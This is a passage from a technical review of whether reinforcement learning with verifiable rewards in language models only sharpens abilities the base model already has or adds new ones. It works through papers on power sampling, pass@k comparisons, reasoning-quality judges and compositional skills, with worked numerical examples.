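Researchers often describe RLVR as sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already rates as likely. Selection by a verifier is a different operation, because a correct answer need not be a likely one. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is correct. To sharpen the distribution, raise each probability to the fourth power and rescale the results to sum to one:

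| Response | Original | Sharpened | Selected by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |

A verifier raises this model's success rate to 100%, but sharpening lowers it. If response 1 had been correct, sharpening would have raised the rate from 50% to 87%. Sharpening therefore helps only to the extent that the model already favors correct responses.

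Raising a model's distribution to a power and reweighting it with a verifier both fit the formula π* ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), but with different rewards. Talwar and colleagues show that a reward of β(α − 1) log π_ref gives a distribution proportional to π_ref^α. This reward comes entirely from the model. A verifier's reward depends on an answer key or a set of tests, so it can make a correct response more probable than a wrong one that the model originally ranked higher.

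Sharpening can fail even when the model usually gets the right answer, because it acts on complete texts rather than on final answers. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong solution 20% of the time and 16 differently worded correct ones 5% of the time each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 6%. Majority voting would handle this case well, since it counts all the solutions that reach the same answer together.

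The difference matters for premise 3. If a gain comes from sharpening alone, the base model already rated the better solutions higher, and training only made it produce them more consistently. If the gain requires a verifier, the model sampled correct solutions but could not reliably identify them.

### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model could improve without outside feedback, given that processing its own outputs cannot create new information. They attribute the improvement to computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a finished response, but finding the most likely of all possible responses can be extremely hard. Training can do much of that search in advance and store the result in the parameters.

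They define a sharpened model as follows. Let y*(x) be the base model's most likely response to prompt x. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

Pr[π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the outer probability is over prompts. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the trained model must give the base model's favourite response at least 95% of the time on at least 90% of prompts.

One of their methods resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the verifier removed. The developers sample N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest probability under the base model, and fine-tune on the responses they kept. How many samples this takes depends on a quantity they call the coverage coefficient:

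C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y*(x) | x)

If the most likely response has a probability of 0.01 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half, C is (100 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,050. The harder half accounts for almost all of it. (This "coverage" concerns the model's favourite response, unlike the share of problems a model can solve.)

Their main guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the method produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model from a total number of samples of order

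C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ ε²)

Here |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, and the guarantee assumes that one of them can reproduce the best-of-N choices. Doubling C doubles the samples needed, while halving ε quadruples them. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes avoid this requirement.

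None of this guarantees correct answers, because the theorem concerns only the most likely response. Huang and colleagues tested whether likely responses are also better, using seven models and six tasks. They drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Fine-tuning some of the models on responses selected this way also improved accuracy.

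### Power sampling

If RLVR mainly sharpens the base model, sharpening it without training should give similar scores. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole solutions with probability proportional to pᵅ. They found α = 4 best for reasoning tasks.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α raises next-token probabilities to the power α, while power sampling raises the probabilities of complete texts to that power. The results can differ. Suppose token a has one possible continuation, giving a text with probability 0.4, and token b has three, giving texts with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, sampling at a temperature of 1/2 weights a by 0.4² = 0.16 and b by 0.6² = 0.36, so b is more likely. Power sampling weights a by 0.4² = 0.16 and b by 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so a, which leads to the most likely complete text, is more likely. Its next-token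 choices therefore depend on how the rest of the solution could go.

Nobody can calculate pᵅ for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. Their version builds a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, using the base model at temperature 1/4.
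2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the rewritten text according to how likely the base model finds it compared with the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rewrites, then add the next block.

If x is the old text, x′ is the new one, and q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x, the probability of accepting the new text is

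min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)]ᵅ × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x))

The algorithm uses no verifier. If the two proposals are equally likely and the new text is half as probable as the old one, the algorithm accepts the new text with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on MATH, using one final answer per problem:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
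|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
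| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain for each Qwen model. This is good evidence that most of that gain was elicitation, because the sampler used only the base model's probabilities. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% of GRPO's gain for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one.

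The results for Phi are less informative. GRPO barely improved its MATH-500 score and made it worse at programming, so GRPO was easy to beat on this model. Phi had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so it was not a base model. For all three models, the comparison is with GRPO trained on one set of mathematics problems, a much smaller run than R1-Zero's.

Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k. But for a solution of average length on MATH-500, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that running it on a set of problems takes about as much computation as generating the attempts for one pass of GRPO training on a set of the same size, with eight attempts per problem. However, power sampling needs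 this extra computation for every new question, whereas GRPO training is done only once.

### Where the gains from power sampling come from

Later methods are much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and reports cutting response time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial solutions in parallel, dropping some and copying others. It matched or beat the original algorithm in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

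Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of uncertain decision points, which tend to occur close together. The original algorithm picks positions to rewrite at random, so much of its computation goes to text where the model has no real alternative. This may explain why methods that use less compute work.

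Talwar and colleagues question whether these methods actually sample from the power distribution. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 parallel solutions, a few soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final set descended from only six distinct beginnings. Similarly, at high α, the Metropolis–Hastings version accepted almost any rewrite that raised the probability and then got stuck.

Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with a much simpler procedure, which generates several low-temperature solutions in parallel and periodically keeps only the partial solutions with the highest probability under the base model. The simpler procedure reproduced most of Power-SMC's gains. They then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution pᵅ, and these models approximated it much more closely than the samplers had. Fine-tuning improved accuracy over low-temperature sampling only when the base model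 already suited the task reasonably well, and the gains were noisy. The researchers conclude that power sampling helps because it finds solutions that are likely under the base model, and that matching pᵅ precisely adds little.

This changes the explanation for Karan and Du's scores, but it still supports the elicitation view. A search guided only by the base model's probabilities needs no verifier, and it returns solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. Training can also store the results of this kind of search. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), choosing among sixteen candidates added 12.4 points to the untrained model's score. A model trained towards the power distribution gained 11.6 points with a single response, and running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more. A large gain that persists without search at test time can therefore come entirely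 from sharpening.

Sharpening sometimes falls well short of RLVR, though. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used reinforcement learning for both, training three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and changing only whether the reward included correctness on the task. Sharpening gave limited gains and was prone to instability, while adding the task reward gave larger and more reliable gains. All three models had already been through instruction tuning, which may have left less to gain from sharpening than in the Qwen base models. Sharpening may also help less on harder problems, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent benefit from power sampling on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base.

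## Comparing base and trained models over many samples

If RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, a base model with enough attempts should solve everything its trained version can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. They conclude that the reasoning abilities of current RLVR models come from, and are bounded by, their base models.

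### Models, tests and settings

Most of the trained mathematics models came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that applied GRPO to the GSM8K and MATH training problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two models with strong AIME scores. Liu and colleagues had trained the first from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second, DAPO-32B, was trained from Qwen2.5-32B with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. The starting models for programming and visual problems had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation.

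| Area | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual problems | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

They sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice of each token to the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability. They generated 128 solutions per problem for most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 for AIME and AMC.

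The base models got no worked examples, only the prompt used to train the other models. This probably lowered their scores, since Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen base models can do far worse with an unsuitable prompt. The base models still overtook the trained ones, which makes the result more convincing.

The curves crossed on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of technical problems with a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME, the RLVR-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model overtook it at large k. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

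### Why the curves cross

A small example shows how a model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one of them while it stops solving the other:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.53 | 0.997 |
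| Trained model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model's pass@1 is more than twice the base model's, but extra attempts hardly help because it nearly always solves the first problem and never solves the second. The base model overtakes it at the fifth attempt.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in the success rates on individual problems. After training, there were more Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on almost every attempt, but also more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that its starting model had solved.

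These counts are small. If chance alone decided which model solved each of the four disputed AIME problems, the base model would solve all four one time in 16. A count of zero also doesn't mean the success rate is zero.

### How much coverage falls

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 for testing. They measured pass@1 and pass@256 as training went on:

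| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the held-out problems, pass@256 ended 5.2 points below the base model's, a net loss of about 43 problems.

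Most of that loss came after step 150. The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on the held-out problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point, and on MATH-500 they raised both scores. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones, which looks like overfitting. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar fall in pass@100 when they fine-tuned for many passes on human-written solutions, so the loss may come partly from repetition on a small training set and not from reinforcement learning itself.

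Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. On the held-out problems, every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They call this difference the sampling efficiency gap and take it as a sign that current algorithms are far from optimal.

The 40-point gap compares one attempt by a trained model with 256 by the base model, so it doesn't measure lost coverage. When the trained models also got 256 attempts, they scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model, and three of the six scored slightly higher than it did. The gap comes from problems that the base model solves occasionally and that training had not yet made reliable. Because these runs stopped well before the models could reliably solve what the base model already solved occasionally, they are a weak test of whether training can go beyond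 the base model's abilities.

### What perplexity can show

Even if two models solve the same problem, they may solve it in different ways. To find out whether the trained models' solutions were already among the base model's possible outputs, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(next token | problem and earlier tokens))

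Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and had the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B each write 16 responses per problem. Under the base model, the perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They infer that the base model is highly likely to generate responses like the trained model's.

A solution can have low perplexity under the base model even if the model would rarely produce it, because perplexity is an average over tokens and one very unlikely token can barely change it. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises only to 1.12, yet the base model would choose that token just once in 10,000 attempts on average. Judged by perplexity, both solutions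 would look typical of the base model, although the second is 9,000 times less likely.

The result does show that the base model assigns high probability to the kind of text the trained model writes, which fits the sharpening account. But it covers only two problems, and Yue and colleagues do not describe restricting it to correct responses. The stronger evidence is that the base models produced correct answers when given enough attempts.

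A starting model sometimes needs many attempts to solve a problem that its trained version can solve. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported four AIME problems that the trained model solved and its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not solve in 64 attempts. According to the project website for Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Yue and colleagues do not claim there that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they say that larger models or more training data might change the outcome.

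### Lucky guesses

A right answer after hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model whose guesses vary more could therefore appear to solve more problems.

Yue and colleagues responded in several ways. They point out that the curves also cross in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests. For AIME, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right that way. That left 18 of the 30 problems, and the curves followed a similar pattern. They also read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, and counted the problems with at least one correct line of reasoning:

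| Hardest solved problems | Base or starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 (filtered) | 5 of 6, and one unclear | 4 of 6 |
| Visual problems | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The GSM8K check is good evidence that guessing does not explain the base model's success on grade-school problems. Guessing is a greater worry on AIME, but the numbers there are too small to show whether it explains the model's success.

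Yue and colleagues present one of the base model's AIME solutions as correct, but it also shows how hard it can be to judge a solution. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed approaches, the model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the solution is much better than a guess, but a strict marker would reject it.

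### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied a stricter standard. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

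They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and then passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training cutoff. The two models differed less on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

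In one AIME problem, four points on a hyperbola form a rhombus, and the task is to find a bound on the square of one diagonal. The base model treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals but still reached the right answer, 480, so the solution counts as a success under ordinary pass@k.

The result depends on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It receives the problem and the solution but no reference solution, checks for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and then outputs yes or no. Wen and colleagues run it three times on each solution and report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the checks to pass.

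If the judge wrongly accepts a flawed solution 20% of the time and the three checks are independent, all three will accept it only 0.8% of the time. The most lenient rule, which requires only one acceptance, will let it through 49% of the time. In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, because the same model may miss the same error each time.

Wrong rejections could also favour the trained model. Suppose the judge rejects half of all sound solutions. If the base model has one sound solution to a problem, it loses credit for that problem half the time, whereas a trained model with 20 sound solutions almost never does. The rule against missing steps may add to this effect, since it penalises brief but valid solutions. Wen and colleagues read cases in which a model had a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its solutions, and they agreed with the judge about the critical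 errors. This makes it less likely that wrong rejections created the gap, though it doesn't test how often the judge accepts flawed solutions.

The two groups therefore agree about the answers but disagree about what counts as solving a problem. Wen and colleagues' judge would probably reject the solution with the two cancelling mistakes. Their results are good evidence that RLVR extended the range of AIME problems DAPO-32B could solve with sound reasoning within 1,024 attempts. But a base model that writes a sound solution less than once in 1,024 attempts could still produce one if given more attempts.

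Wen and colleagues also tested programming, where guessing matters much less. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, both trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, generally kept a lead over it with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for DeepCoder-14B, which also started from a distilled model, so the result varies with the model and the training recipe. In mathematics, a Skywork model trained from the same distilled model showed no clear advantage at large k, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught it most of what it could learn from rewards for correct answers.

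### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

The verifier in RLVR checks only the answer, but Wen and colleagues offer a proof that the reasoning should improve too. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is larger than β, GRPO gives sound solutions a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and a fifth of the solutions are sound, the average advantage is 1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones.

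This theorem describes how sound solutions that the model already writes become more common with training, as expected under the elicitation argument. It does not show that training adds an ability, and it does not cover problems the model has not trained on.

The improvement was incomplete even on the training problems. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and looked at problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. On the median problem, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the solutions with right answers. Once every attempt at a problem gets the right answer, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it cannot correct the remaining flaws in the reasoning.

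Lucky guesses inflate pass@k for trained models as well as for base models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2024, the model's score was much lower, and levelled off near 64 attempts, when the reasoning also had to be right. *FAPO* (2025) reports that flawed solutions with right answers persist throughout training. They speed up learning early on, when the model cannot yet write fully correct solutions, but may later reinforce flawed reasoning.

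Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether trained models use their written reasoning. They trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry, number puzzles and matrix manipulation. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed, to see whether the answer depended on the reasoning. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the question, to see whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

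RLVR improved accuracy, but dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as RLVR. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions before RLVR raised both scores substantially.

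Neither of these scores measures whether the steps are correct, and most of the tasks are easier than AIME problems to answer without working through them. The results therefore do not contradict Wen and colleagues, but they mean that a rise in accuracy, or even in pass@k, is not enough to show that a model reasons better. Rewarding intermediate steps does not guarantee sound reasoning either. In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that rewarding only the process often led to contradictory reasoning.

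### Lost ability or lost variety

When a trained model stops solving a problem, it may have lost the ability, or it may be repeating the same wrong approach. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, could not fall if training ideally shifted probability toward correct solutions on each problem separately. Any drop must therefore come from the limited number of samples or from the way training on one problem affects others.

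*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explores the second possibility in a simplified mathematical model, where training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies that all problems share. Suppose one strategy solves two of three problems, another solves only the third, and the language model picks each half the time, so its pass@1 is 50%. If training raises the first strategy's share to 95%, pass@1 rises to 65%, but success on the third problem falls from 50% to 5%. The paper proves that when strategies specialise in this way, every gain in pass@1 lowers success on some problem. The curves must cross if success falls on the hardest problems. A real model can avoid this trade-off if it learns which strategy suits which problem, or learns a new strategy.

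Sampling settings can exaggerate a loss of ability after training. Suppose a solution requires a token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.3, and one other token has the remaining 0.7. At temperature 0.6, the model picks the required token about 20% of the time. If training lowers the token's probability to 0.1, the same temperature reduces that to 2.5%, and the top-p limit then excludes the token altogether. The trained model would never solve the problem under these settings, although training made the required token only three times less likely.

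To test for lost variety, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, the matching temperature was 0.9, high enough to bring the token in the example back within the limit. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the loss. However, entropy measures variety from token to token, and a higher temperature may vary the wording of an approach without restoring other approaches.

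*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports evidence of a deeper loss in a model from ProRL, an unusually long RLVR run. It tested nine problems on which the trained model persistently failed but the base model had written a complete solution with the right answer. The trained model was given the opening of that solution, and 32 continuations were sampled. It never succeeded when given the first 8, 32 or 128 tokens. It succeeded 0.7% of the time with 512 tokens, 2.3% with 2,048 and 17.2% with 4,096.

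Even when given a correct opening, the model usually went back to its most common wrong answer. If it had only stopped choosing such openings, supplying one should have helped much more. But these nine problems were extreme cases, and a strong habit can hide an ability without erasing it, as with the password-locked models. A short round of fine-tuning, like the one that unlocked many of those models, would better test whether the ability was gone.

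Changes to training can also reduce the loss in pass@k at large k. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose, although the base model still scored higher at large k. But adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and sharply lowered pass@128. Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong solutions and avoided the loss within the range of k they tested.

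Another option is to reward the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If its success rate is p, this objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, the slope is 5.6 at a success rate of 0.05 but only 0.0000008 at 0.9. Training then concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and barely reinforces solutions that are already reliable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies objectives of this kind.

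### When training raises coverage

Coverage sometimes rises after training. ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, and Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on an early pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Training can produce such gains just by making rare solutions more common, so they are compatible with elicitation.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with questions about facts. Trained models clearly outperformed base models with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made facts already stored in the model easier to recall. Facts are a useful comparison because a model usually cannot work out an obscure date or name from other knowledge, as it might the solution to a mathematics problem.

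A larger gap appears in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The starting model, already fine-tuned for the task, solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.2% with eight attempts and 96.3% with 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

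Judged by what each model can solve in 256 attempts, training built new abilities here. The gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, and more attempts might narrow it further. Still, the result shows that the starting model does not always catch up within a few hundred attempts.

### Distillation as a control

Finding no new abilities after RLVR is informative only if the test can detect them, so Yue and colleagues included a model that had learned from a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on solutions written by R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested, while the pass@k of the RLVR model from the same base fell below the base model's at large k.

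The distilled model's results show that training can raise the whole curve and that pass@k can detect this. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, whereas RLVR stays within the base model's limits. But the distilled and RLVR models differ in more than the source of their solutions. DeepSeek's distillation used about 800,000 examples, as in its comparison with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, while the RLVR model came from a much shorter run. A fairer comparison would use the same problems and the same amount of training for both models.

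Wen and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from DAPO-32B, which is the same base model after RLVR. The solutions were to DAPO-32B's own training problems. The fine-tuned model nearly matched DAPO-32B on AIME. Most of what DAPO-32B had gained from RLVR could therefore pass to the base model through written solutions, whether those solutions contained new skills or only showed it which existing skills to use.

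Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, combined outside solutions with the model's own writing. Their method adapts the power sampling algorithm of Karan and Du:

1. Show the model a question, an expert solution and the beginning of a response, and have it continue in its own words.
2. Pick a random position in the response and have the model rewrite everything after it, with the expert solution still in view.
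3. Keep the new version if the model would find it more likely than the old one without seeing the expert solution.
4. After ten rewrites, extend the response and repeat until it is complete.
5. Fine-tune the model on the finished responses.

This method has the same ideal target as the E-step of ReST-EM, which is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. But ReST-EM can only use correct solutions that the model happens to sample, while this method starts from a correct solution and rewrites it to be closer to how the model would naturally write. As with STaR's hints, the model writes the text, but much of the content comes from outside the model. About 94% to 96% of the rewritten solutions remained correct.

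On harder MATH problems, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on the original expert solutions lowered its accuracy from 31.5% to 24.3%. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions raised it to 49.5%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. The rewriting also had to suit the model being trained. In chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 66.0% with solutions rewritten for it but only 57.3% with solutions rewritten for another model.

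Karan and colleagues also measured pass@k in chemistry for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The fine-tuned model kept a large lead over the starting model up to the highest k they tested. It also solved some problems that the starting model had failed every time, in one case with a success rate of 67.2%. They take this as evidence of new capabilities.

This is good evidence that training on outside solutions can extend what a model solves in a fixed number of attempts. The 67.2% figure is harder to interpret, because some of the chemistry questions are multiple choice. A model that guessed at random among four options would fail 20 times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Failing all 20 attempts at such a question would therefore suggest that the starting model consistently preferred a wrong option. Correcting that preference could take much less new knowledge than learning to solve the problem.

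## Building new skills by combining old ones

Researchers rarely know exactly what was in a model's pretraining data, so they cannot use standard mathematics tests to determine where an ability came from. Some have therefore invented tasks that are unlikely to appear in any training text, and they often teach the model the component skills first. They can then check whether the model, after self-training, combines those skills in ways it almost never managed before.

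### How small gains per step add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Modest improvements in each step change this dramatically:

| Success rate per step | Whole task, one attempt | Whole task, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
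| 0.7 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 36% | Almost always |

An evaluator who drew 256 samples from the model in the first row would almost certainly find no correct solution. After training raises its success rate to 0.95 per step, the model succeeds on more than a third of single attempts. As with the earlier five-step problem, the ability to solve the whole problem is new by a practical sampling standard, although none of the individual steps is new.

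If someone checked each step and let the original model retry the ones it got wrong, the model would finish the task after about 40 step attempts on average. In that sense, training only made the steps more reliable. But this assumes that the model can already choose the next step and use the previous result. If it can't, training would also have to teach it to combine the steps.

### Training on single operations

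Wang and colleagues tested whether better steps are enough. They invented four symbolic systems. In one, loosely based on the Enigma machine, the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters position by position, wrapping from Z back to A, so A,C,Z plus B,B,C gives B,D,B. The others use coded steps along a number line, knitting instructions that cancel each other out, and moves of a Rubik's Cube.

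Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. They sampled the starting and trained models 128 times each per problem. Of the problems the starting models never solved, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on those 22.6% was about 60%.

The training set contained only single-operation problems, so the verifier could not have selected any of these longer solutions. Premise 3 of the elicitation argument may hold for the single operations, but it fails for the complete solutions if "already did" means that the model could solve the problem within 128 samples.

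Wang and colleagues also tested the models on each step of a longer problem separately, giving them the correct results of the earlier steps. They multiplied the success rates on the steps and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, so the product accounted for about half to nine-tenths of the variation in success on the whole problem. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that amplifying existing skills can create new abilities.

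Part of the gain may have come from learning the notation. Rewards on the single-operation problems started near zero and rose sharply within 100 updates. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct result in the wrong form counted as a failure. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, though this mostly didn't happen with the Qwen models.

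### When reliable steps are not enough

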